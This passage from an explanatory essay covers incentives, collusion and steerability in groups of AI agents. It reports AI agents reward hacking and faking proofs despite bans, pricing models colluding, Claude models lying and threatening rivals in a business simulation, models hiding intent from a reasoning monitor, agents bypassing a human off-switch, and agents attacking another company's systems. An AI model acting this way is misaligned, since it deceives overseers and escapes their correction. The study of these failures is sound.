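| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The third principle rewards the poorer players' sacrifice, but the richer player loses half of what they put in and has little reason to continue.

The researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to play and vote as those people did. They then trained a program to find the rule that these virtual players would vote for, tried the rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process. In the final tests, each group of real players tried two rules and voted on which to use for a last, paid round. The learned rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the second principle and 54.5% against the third. When the starting inequality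 was greatest, it did no better than the third principle.

The learned rule resembled the third principle but paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In a separate test, 63.3% of players preferred the learned rule to these human referees.

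The researchers also trained a second rule on virtual players that maximised only their own income. With unequal starting coins, this rule gave nearly everything to the three poorer players. When real people played under it, the richer ones soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2% of voters preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the two rules did equally well. This matters for the tax experiments because a planner trained on perfectly selfish agents can find a good rule for people in some conditions and a bad one in others, and its designers may not know which until they try it.

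### Sharing a pool that can run out

The fund in that game starts afresh every round, but when people take too much from a fishery, forest or budget today, they have less to share tomorrow. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues studied such a resource in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024). A pool starts with 200 units, its maximum. Each round, a manager hands out units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40%, and the game ends if the pool reaches zero. If the manager hands out all 200 units, the players have to return about 143 to refill the pool, which leaves them 57 to keep.

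The manager can't force anyone to return anything, and the players can't talk to one another. The researchers compared three hand-written rules with a program trained on virtual players to maximise what all four took home over the whole game. Forty groups of real people played under each rule:

| How the manager divides the pool | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Players left at the end |
|---|---|---|
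| Equally | 5% | All four |
| Half equally, half by what each player returned | 30% | All four |
| Only by what each player returned | 60% | Never all four |
| Learned rule | 65% | All four in more than half of them |

Equal division rewarded players who returned nothing. Under division in proportion to returns, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and so could never return anything again. Under the learned rule, players together took home about 150% more than under the best hand-written rule, and their shares were more equal than under division by returns alone.

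The program usually cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, and then tempted them back with a generous offer. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller. The researchers turned the second habit into a formula that they could explain to players. If *R* is the size of the pool, the manager divides a share *w* of it equally and the rest according to what each player returned, where

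*w* = (*R*/200)²²

When the pool is full, everything is divided equally. The portion divided equally falls to 32% at 190 units and 10% at 180. So players who return little get almost nothing until the others have rebuilt the pool, and then everyone gets another chance.

This formula did as well as the learned rule in one experiment. In the next, a retrained version of the program produced more in total, but the formula produced a more equal result. Players also called the formula fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again. Training the program had helped people discover a fixed formula that could then replace it.

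Results from simulated players carried over to real players better here than in the tax experiments. The virtual players predicted how real people would do under each rule, including the new formula, which was not in their training data. But the real players were strangers in groups of four who could not organise, while fishers who share a bay for decades can complain about the manager, form alliances or fish at night. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the approach to a network of many small pools, where a planner divides each pool among neighbours, but it uses only simulated players.

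### Power moves to the reward function

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose what the program should maximise. In *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) ask what would happen if whole societies worked this way. They start from technology publisher Tim O'Reilly's proposal to regulate society through measurement and feedback instead of fixed laws and inspections. His model was the ride-hailing company Uber, where passengers rate drivers and drivers with poor ratings lose access to the app.

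They start from the fact that nobody inside such a system controls it. Drivers want fares and passengers want rides, and each responds to a score without seeing the whole system. People adapt to the scores, so over time the group moves towards whatever the scoring rule rewards. Automatic incentives can therefore shift power "to the locus of the reward function", meaning that whoever writes the rule steers the group without giving orders. Participants may still feel free because they make every choice themselves.

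A local experiment in Suining, a county in China, shows how much power such a rule can have. Citizens started with 1,000 points and lost 50 for a drunk-driving conviction and 35 for having a child without permission. Their scores sorted them into classes from A to D, and the top classes had better access to jobs. Officials had decided that an unapproved birth was 70% as bad as drunk driving, and nobody could adapt to the scores without accepting that judgement. The county dropped the classes after state media criticised them. China's national system used blacklists instead of a single score.

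The argument applies only partly to Bitcoin. Its inventor wrote the reward rule, but each miner decides which version of the software to run, so no single authority can change the rule. This also makes flaws harder to fix. In the voting experiment, the players' votes set the goal, which spread the power further, but the researchers still decided to use votes for this and chose which rules would compete.

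Cristianini and Scantamburlo also doubt that people can freely opt out of a scoring system. As more people join, those who stay out lose more, until joining is voluntary in name only. How much this matters depends on who has authority over the scoring rules and whether the people under them can challenge them.

### Markets where AI agents trade for people

A market seems to need no central reward function, because prices adjust as people buy and sell. Several proposals would let AI agents do the trading. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) gives the example of two people's assistants trying to book the same room for the same night, where one may give way in return for virtual currency. Suppose the room is worth 60 credits to one person and 25 to the other. If the second person's agent gives way for 40 credits, the first person is better off by 20 credits and the second by 15. Both agents have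 a reason to misstate what the room is worth, so the market still needs rules that reward honesty.

*Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes auctions, modelled on online advertising, in which an exchange announces a user's task and groups of agents bid to do it. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) lists what such markets would need, including ways to verify an agent's identity, payments at machine speed, and service directories that agents can read.

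The evidence comes mostly from simulations. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment for studying markets in which AI agents search and trade on behalf of consumers and businesses. *Diagon* (2026) is a similar testbed for labour markets, and reviews earlier experiments in which language models acted as negotiators, consumers and firms. The models in those experiments behaved strategically, cooperated, adapted and showed biases. We can therefore expect agents to respond to whatever a market rewards, which might include jointly keeping prices high. This evidence doesn't establish that people would be better off having agents trade for them than trading themselves.

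### Whose welfare, and by what weights

Better training can find a rule that scores higher, but it can't determine how rules should be scored. Suppose one tax rule leaves two people with incomes of 100 and 20 coins, and another leaves them with 60 and 40. If a coin counts the same for both people, the first rule scores higher, by 120 to 100. If a coin counts three times as much for the poorer person, the second scores higher, with 60 + 3 × 40 = 180 against 100 + 3 × 20 = 160. The second rule scores higher whenever a coin counts more than twice as much for the poorer person. More data could give better estimates of how each rule affects incomes, but it can't settle whether a coin should count that much more.

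The same reversal occurred in the AI Economist's simulations. The Saez formula always beat a version of the US federal income tax on the measure that gives poorer agents more weight, but often lost to it on equality multiplied by total income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that the ranking of the learned taxes depends on the welfare measure the designer chooses. It adds that the ranking depends on the assumption that people can't respond in ways the simulation leaves out, such as moving abroad.

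A market of agents gives more weight to people who can spend more. If the person who values the room at 60 credits has only 20, their agent can't make the payment, and a richer person who cares less about the room may get it.

Voting gives everyone the same weight, but Koster, Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge that it can let a majority benefit at a minority's expense. They suggest building minority protections like those in many legal systems into the program's goal, and say that elected people should still make the policy decisions. Someone must also decide who gets a vote. The four players in the shared-pool game could refill the pool for themselves, but a real fishery also matters to people who are not yet born, whose votes cannot be collected for training.

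## How incentives and rewards fail when many respond at once

The AI Economist's planner could handle tax avoidance because it had trained with agents that avoided tax. Designers rarely get that much practice with a real group. Its members may raise their measured results without doing the work, neglect work that nobody measures, collude, or copy bad behaviour from one another. A better payment or reward function can fix some of these failures, but others persist until somebody has the power to enforce a rule.

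### Gaming the measure

A measure is useful as long as it rises and falls with something people care about. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that such links tend to break once a government relies on them to control the economy. His observation became a general rule, Goodhart's law, which people usually quote in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

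The link breaks because there is usually a way to raise the measure without doing the work. Suppose the bookkeeping firm rewards its sixty AI agents for every tax return that passes an automatic check, which only tests whether the totals add up. When a return is off by $300, an agent can track down the mistake or enter $300 under "other expenses". No agent had a reason to invent an expense before the reward, but now it is the quickest way to pass. Soon nearly every return passes, and the owner can no longer tell from a pass whether a return is correct.

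Large groups find such shortcuts sooner. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding a shortcut in any week, an agent working alone will more likely than not go a year without finding it. If sixty agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it in the first week is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

AI researchers call this kind of gaming reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied it by giving agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Even so, 7% of the agents working alone cheated, for example by writing code that simply returned the wrong answer the test required.

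Vaid then told some agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the 68 agents told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't. The added sentence didn't explain how to cheat, and the ban on cheating still applied.

The right fix here is a better measure. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, because agents can't tailor their code to tests they can't see. Similarly, the bookkeeping firm could check a sample of returns against the original invoices.

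### Neglecting what nobody measures

Rewards can also go wrong when nobody cheats. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the multitask problem, in which a job has several parts but pay depends on only some of them. Tying more pay to the measured parts draws effort away from the rest.

Take an employee of the bookkeeping firm who works eight hours a day. A tax return takes her an hour and is worth $50 to the firm. She also spends two hours a day answering colleagues' questions, which prevents mistakes that would cost the firm $200. The owner can count returns but can't see who helped whom. On a flat salary, she has nothing to gain by ignoring the questions. A bonus of $10 per return changes that:

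| Pay | Returns | Hours helping | Value of the work | Bonus | Value minus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | 6 | 2 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Salary plus $10 per return | 8 | 0 | $400 | $80 | $320 |

The number of returns rises by a third, so the bonus looks like a success in the owner's figures, but the firm is $180 a day worse off. A bigger bonus would only cost more. The damage also grows when everyone responds at once. If one of the firm's four employees stops answering questions, the other three may cover for her, but a bonus for all four could quickly lead all of them to stop.

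Enforcement wouldn't solve this, because all eight returns are genuine and nobody has broken a rule. If someone can observe helping, the owner could pay at least $10 an hour for it. Otherwise, a smaller bonus or none may be best, provided people will do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. This is one reason employers who could pay by the piece often pay salaries instead.

A machine learns nothing from a reward that never changes, so designers of reward functions can't use the equivalent of a flat salary. They can instead add more terms to the reward. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the reward for the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines the team's result with a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay. Such terms can cover work that the final score misses, but each one is another measure that agents can game. An agent might, for instance, earn a collaboration bonus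 by sending messages that nobody needs.

### How pricing programs learn to collude

Sellers who collude keep prices above the competitive level and punish anyone who undercuts them. Without the punishment, each seller would gain by cutting its price. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day at a high price. One cuts its price and earns $140 that day by taking the other's customers. The rival then cuts too, and both earn $60 the next day, then $75 and $90 as prices recover. Over four days the first shop earns $365, which is less than the $400 it would have earned by leaving its price alone. A seller that considers only today's profit would still cut its price.

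Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that programs can learn this by trial and error. They let pairs of programs set prices in a simulated market using Q-learning, a simple method in which each program keeps a table of estimates. Each estimate is the long-run profit to expect from charging a certain price, given the two prices in the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 pairs of previous prices, so the table has 3,375 entries. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. It then corrects the entry it used:

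new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. If the rival responds to a price cut with low prices, the next period's estimates are low, which lowers the estimate for cutting the price.

By the end of training, the programs earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned over competing firms. High profits alone could have meant that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money. When the programs gave future profits little weight (δ = 0.35), punishment mattered less, and the extra profit fell to 16% of the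 cartel's.

*Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) reproduced the 70–90% range with software rewritten in another programming language. The result matters because nobody had told the programs to collude and they could communicate only through prices. But at typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, far longer than a real shop could keep experimenting.

### Evidence from real markets

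The best evidence outside simulations comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Profit margins didn't rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In an earlier working paper, Assad estimated the increase at 28% in two-station markets where both had the software. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, stations without rivals should have gained too, so weaker competition is the likelier explanation.

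A study of similar software in Brazil was less conclusive. Truth on the Market's *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (2026) reports that the competition authority's economists found a modest price increase at stations using a program called Aprix, as well as a risk of coordination. They did not find a cartel and warned that other factors could explain the higher prices.

One seller's fast pricing program may be enough to raise prices across a market. WTOP's *What’s ‘algorithmic coercion’* (2026) describes research by Alexander MacKay, an economist at the University of Virginia, on sellers that watch rivals' prices and react in real time. If a seller matches every price cut almost immediately, its rivals have little reason to cut, and prices can rise. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging that the company had raised prices on products where rivals tended to match it,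 then kept them up once the rivals followed. Amazon rejects the allegations and the case continues, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn’t Always Drive Prices Higher*.

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that pricing algorithms may lead to lower prices than ordinary competition when they also bid for advertising and searching for products takes customers a lot of effort.

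Competition law is a weak defence because it mostly targets explicit agreements, and programs like those of Calvano and colleagues never make one. Authorities have more grounds to act when competitors share an adviser. In the United States, the Department of Justice and several states have brought cases against RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the department has reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and that a federal court has let the states proceed against RealPage and three landlords. But a federal court has blocked part of a New York law on setting rents by algorithm, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

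### Language models as sellers

Language models can arrive at high prices without 850,000 rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of them set prices for competing firms. The models were told to maximise long-term profit, with no hint that they should cooperate, and could communicate only through their prices. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. The result also held with GPT-5.2, added in a 2026 update.

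To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a session and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Reasoning about avoiding price wars was therefore one cause of the high prices, not just the model's explanation for them.

Anthropic found much the same with groups of three to eight agents. They explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

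Whether pricing agents keep prices high depends on how companies set them up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Among ordinary learning programs, 25 of 28 pairings ended near the competitive price after ten million periods. Language models that saw the full price history and chose a new price every period kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. When language models saw only a summary of past results and revised their pricing plan every 25 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what kept prices high.

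Real sellers also differ from one another, whereas most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out. But differences don't guarantee competition. In some of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, one agent set a high price, the other priced just below it, and both prices stayed well above cost.

In all these experiments, the sellers' goal produced the results a seller would want. A difference reward that counted customers' losses could remove the motive to collude, but no seller has a reason to use one, so someone else has to enforce competition.

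Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether enforcement reduces collusion more than a written ban does. Pairs of language models chose how much of several products to sell, and could collude by dividing the products between them. Without any rule, half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion. Adding a ban to the models' instructions did not reliably improve the results. In a third version, a program monitored public market data for signs of coordination and applied penalties announced in advance. Severe collusion fell to five of 90 runs (5.6%). The simple simulated market gave the program all the market data it needed, whereas real authorities have to prove coordination from much poorer evidence.

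### How cheating spreads

Even if only one agent in a group finds a way to cheat, the others may learn it from that agent's work. Vaid studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, which means that the design and predictions were fixed in advance. They involved 20,111 agents built on six commercial models, mostly OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In many of them, agents could read a shared record of code that their teammates had submitted for the same faulty tests. What they saw there made a large difference:

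| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no label, and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, and the same warning | 82% |

These figures come from several experiments, so the smaller differences are not exact comparisons.

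An accepted cheat shows other agents a method that works and suggests that the system tolerates it. Vaid's results suggest that both matter. Removing the approval reduced copying, but many agents still used the method as long as they could see it. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore help, though Vaid didn't test this. Warnings worked much better before the system accepted the cheat than afterwards.

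Cheating spreads through a network if each cheater converts more than one other agent on average. Suppose each cheater has six honest neighbours and a one in three chance of converting each of them. On average it produces two new cheaters, who produce four more, and so on until few honest agents remain. If the chance is one in ten, each cheater converts only 0.6 agents on average, and the cheating dies out.

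Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads through this kind of network can depend on the task.

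Cheating can carry over to new work. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%).

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so it is too early to credit the developer's methods in general. The same paper found that a system can send more tasks to agents that cheat, which would make the problem worse because cheaters would gain both imitators and influence.

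Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In a case study from Google DeepMind, a cheat arose and spread without anyone planting it.

### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They wanted to see how 100 agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro would collaborate on 71 mathematical conjectures, written in a language that lets a program check proofs. The agents could post on a public board and send each other private messages. Every proof that passed the check went into a shared library. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned them that the system would detect cheating and give no credit for it.

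The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents genuinely solved 37 problems in 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the checking system that let fake proofs pass. The library published the fakes automatically, and agents searching it for good techniques found the fakes and worked out the trick. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

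The researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Nine per cent simply cheated, and another 5% refused at first and then joined in. Sixty-two per cent never noticed the cheating, and 24% objected.

The scoring rule helps explain why some agents converted to cheating, including one that wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" Each problem locked permanently to whoever submitted first. Suppose a genuine proof takes an hour and a fake takes two minutes. If every agent could earn credit for every problem, an honest agent would lose nothing when another cheated. With the lock, one cheater could take 30 problems in that hour, and the honest agent might finish its proof after the problem was already taken. Cheating therefore earned more credit than honest work and also reduced the credit that honest agents could earn.

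Clark (2026) lists another motive in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research. Some agents saw fake proofs enter the library without penalty and concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. These explanations rest on what the agents wrote, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that had no lock. However, The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

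The objectors warned others, boycotted the work and filed detailed reports of the flaw, but nobody read the reports during the run. The agents also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever submitted it.

A better reward would have helped. Removing the lock would have given honest agents less reason to give up, and the system could have delayed payment until others had checked the work, which the business directory Locationary showed years ago was possible. But the fakes would still have entered the library, and the agents that cheated from the start did so without pressure from rivals. A corrected checking program would have stopped this trick, but the researchers argue that repairing flaws one at a time favors the cheats because they move faster. That seems right for a large group like this one, in which objectors found the problem within minutes and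 lacked only the power to act on it.

### What training may teach

Vaid's experiments all used models that had already been trained. Developers now also train agents in groups, which may make some of these failures more likely. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson considers what agents might learn from three kinds of training.

Agents trained cooperatively, to achieve a shared result, can learn useful habits. *Avalon-M1* cites an experiment in which agents playing hide-and-seek for a team reward developed a division of labour, and it trains its own language-model agents on one collective reward, leaving them to learn their roles. But agents may also learn to follow a group into doing something it shouldn't. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction contributed to this in a 2026 security incident, though that diagnosis does not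 come from a controlled test. Anderson also conjectures that limits on message length will push agents towards messages that people find hard to read.

Relative-credit training rewards each agent according to its apparent contribution. Anderson expects it to encourage agents to claim credit for others' work or to hide their methods so that nobody can copy them. This too is conjecture, though it follows from the incentives. A true difference reward would give an agent nothing for a false claim, but a program that estimates credit from messages and records might be easier to fool. The closest evidence comes from *The Missing Half* (2026), in which three models trained at the same time, competed to win, and could each tamper with the recorded results. The model that started with the highest recorded score tampered least, and the other two tampered substantially more.

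The strongest evidence of harm is for competitive training. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses, Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When the company left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. That result is better evidence than a developer's opinion, but it doesn't show which kind of training was responsible because both were removed together.

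*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar tendency in simple games where private and shared interests conflict. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns to raise its own reward, made initially cooperative models opportunistic. A method that accounts for how the other agent learns produced higher joint rewards, and the models still resisted exploitation by greedy opponents. Better training can therefore reduce conflict between agents, at least in the three two-player games tested.

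Penalising the bad behaviour that a monitor detects can lead a model to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to detect cheating on programming tasks from a model's written reasoning. When they included the monitor's output in the training reward, models under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning.

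## Why such systems become hard to steer

A model that hides its intentions is hard to watch, but a group can be hard to steer even when nobody in it hides anything. Steerability is how far an accountable body, such as an owner, a regulator or a parliament, can change what the whole does, in time and at a bearable cost. The bookkeeping firm's owner could lack any of the four things this takes:

| What the owner needs | How it could be missing |
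|---|---|
| To see what the whole is doing | Every return passes its check, and nobody adds up the invented expenses |
| A lever that changes it | The fault is in the model, which only the supplier can retrain |
| Time to act | The agents file 500 returns before the first client complains |
| To be able to bear the cost of stopping | Without the agents, the firm would miss the tax deadline |

A system becomes hard to steer if even one of the things needed to steer it is missing. For example, anyone can see every Bitcoin transaction, but the currency has no owner who could change its rules.

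Stopping a system can become more disruptive without anyone noticing. Suppose the firm's four people could prepare 160 returns a week by themselves. When the firm handles 200 a week, switching off the agents for a week leaves 40 clients waiting. Once the agents have allowed the firm to grow to 800 a week, it leaves 640 waiting. The owner is then much less likely to switch them off, despite having the same ability and right to do so.

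*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people could keep formal authority over a whole society after losing effective influence. A constitution or organisation chart that puts people in charge is therefore weak evidence that they could change course. Accountability matters too, because a dictator with good data and an obedient police force might steer a country very effectively without answering to its people.

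### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. To protect its shares against a fall, a mutual fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Regulators did not name the seller, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company replied that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and did not intend to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, 2010).

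The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. A sale of this size would usually take about five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. It averaged 3,750 contracts a minute instead of 250.

Under the rule, the program sold more when trading was heavy, as if the market could then absorb more. But high-frequency traders were buying contracts and quickly reselling them, often to one another. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If the same traders then passed contracts around until a minute's volume reached 60,000, it would sell 5,400, even if no new long-term buyer had arrived.

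The selling ran from 2:32 to 2:51 pm, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Extracts from the official findings in TraderPlanet show that share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close and fell another 5–6% within minutes. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 990 points, or about 9%. It ended the day down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

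That afternoon, people at the fund could have stopped its program and people at the exchange could have halted trading, but the intervention that worked on the futures was automatic. At 2:45, the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which its price began to recover. A person would have needed more than five seconds just to work out what was happening.

Understanding the event took far longer. The regulators released their final findings on 30 September, almost five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The findings contained no specific recommendations for preventing another crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to manipulating the market, but how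 much he contributed is still disputed.

The second stage of the crash hit individual shares. Many trading firms had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too sharply, so that someone could check for errors. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many firms stopped at once, few buyers were left and some shares briefly traded for a penny. A regulator inspecting each program separately might well have approved them all.

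### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a model of why an AI system might choose to be corrigible. The system can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. Its goal is a good result for the human, but it is uncertain what the human values.

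Suppose a machine's estimates give an action an equal chance of being worth +6 or −4. Acting is then worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for a human who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when its value is positive, so waiting is worth 3 on average. If the human is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 2. If the human decides at random, waiting is worth 0.5, so the machine does better by acting.

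Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out how much doubt is enough. If the system's beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve, it waits when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Here μ is the value the system expects, σ is its uncertainty and β is how erratic it believes the human to be. When σ and β are both 1, it waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. If σ falls to 0.5, that range shrinks to between −0.125 and 0.125. A system therefore stops asking the human when it becomes more certain of the value or comes to believe the human is more erratic.

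The main result of the paper is that agents who would each wait when alone may not wait as a group. An earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues gives a simple example. Two countries each have an AI system that defends against cyberattacks, and both systems detect the same threat. The first number in each cell is the first system's payoff, and the second number is the other's:

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
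|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. The second does the same when the first is off, so each system is corrigible by itself. When both are on and both wait, they get 6 each and neither has a reason to change. But if one acts, the other gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting, so both acting is also an equilibrium, and it gives each system half of what it would get if both waited. With these numbers, a system does better by acting once it puts the chance of the other acting above two-thirds.

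The two countries are rivals, so the conflict may not seem surprising. The final version of the paper finds the same problem inside one company, where everyone wants the same outcome. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either of them. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If the other campaign is certain not to run, each agent prefers to ask the manager, which it values at 0.49. If the other agent is going to launch without asking, the choice changes:

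| This agent's choice | First agent expects | Second agent expects |
|---|---|---|
| Launch too | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ask the manager | −0.18 | 0.03 |
| Scrap its own campaign | −0.48 | −0.48 |

If an agent asks for permission, the manager can choose to run only the other agent's campaign, which the asking agent expects to do harm. To prevent this, the agent launches its own campaign without asking. If both agents asked, each would expect a payoff of about 0.4, but the first could then gain slightly by launching, and the second would respond by launching too. The only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random is the one where both launch without permission.

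These results depend on strong assumptions. The agents can bypass the manager's switch, they choose at the same time, and they can't talk to each other. The margins are small, and the manager chooses the better of two options only 73% of the time when that option is worth one point more.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that agents who are corrigible alone stay corrigible together if the combined value of their actions is just the sum of the separate values. They call this safe case a knife edge. Suppose that running both actions adds a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent acts, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would expect to add 0.55, which is above the 0.5 limit, so it would stop asking. An agent that expects 0.2 would reach only 0.35 and would still ask. Small interactions therefore mainly affect agents already close to the limit.

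Testing each agent with the others switched off can't show a company that the group will accept correction, because both examples would pass that test. The result doesn't establish how often real groups escape correction.

Monitoring can fail for a similar reason. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless, and then gave them to other copies of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring missed this because the harm was in how the tasks fitted together.

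### The 2026 incident

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately coordinated without permission and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Researchers still disagree about how much the agents acted as a group.

The records were too long for people to read in full. Simon (2026) notes in *The Crowd in the Machine* that the investigators relied partly on automated tools and warned that their analysis might overstate the coordination. Grinbaum (2026) adds in *The Hermon Moment* that the AI systems used to select material were sometimes too sympathetic to the agents they were examining.

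It is also unclear whether the group made its members behave worse. Some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason for continuing, which resembles how cheating spread in Vaid's experiments. But Anderson points out that the agents most likely to find the group were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have used it to justify what they would have done anyway.

Grinbaum and Simon also disagree about what the agents formed. Grinbaum argues that they formed a lasting social order, because conventions and projects outlived the agents that started them and later agents treated the group's demands as reasons to act. But Grinbaum doesn't claim that this order met the stricter tests for a group agent. Simon stresses that some agents refused to join or challenged the others, and prefers to describe a range of responses rather than a single actor.

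The incident is weak evidence about ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse. It is stronger evidence that giving agents separate instructions is not enough to keep them separate.

### Gradual disempowerment

The flash crash was over before people could respond. A slower process would give them years, but they might no longer be in a position to use them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over society without any sudden takeover. The argument has four steps:

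1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and consent.
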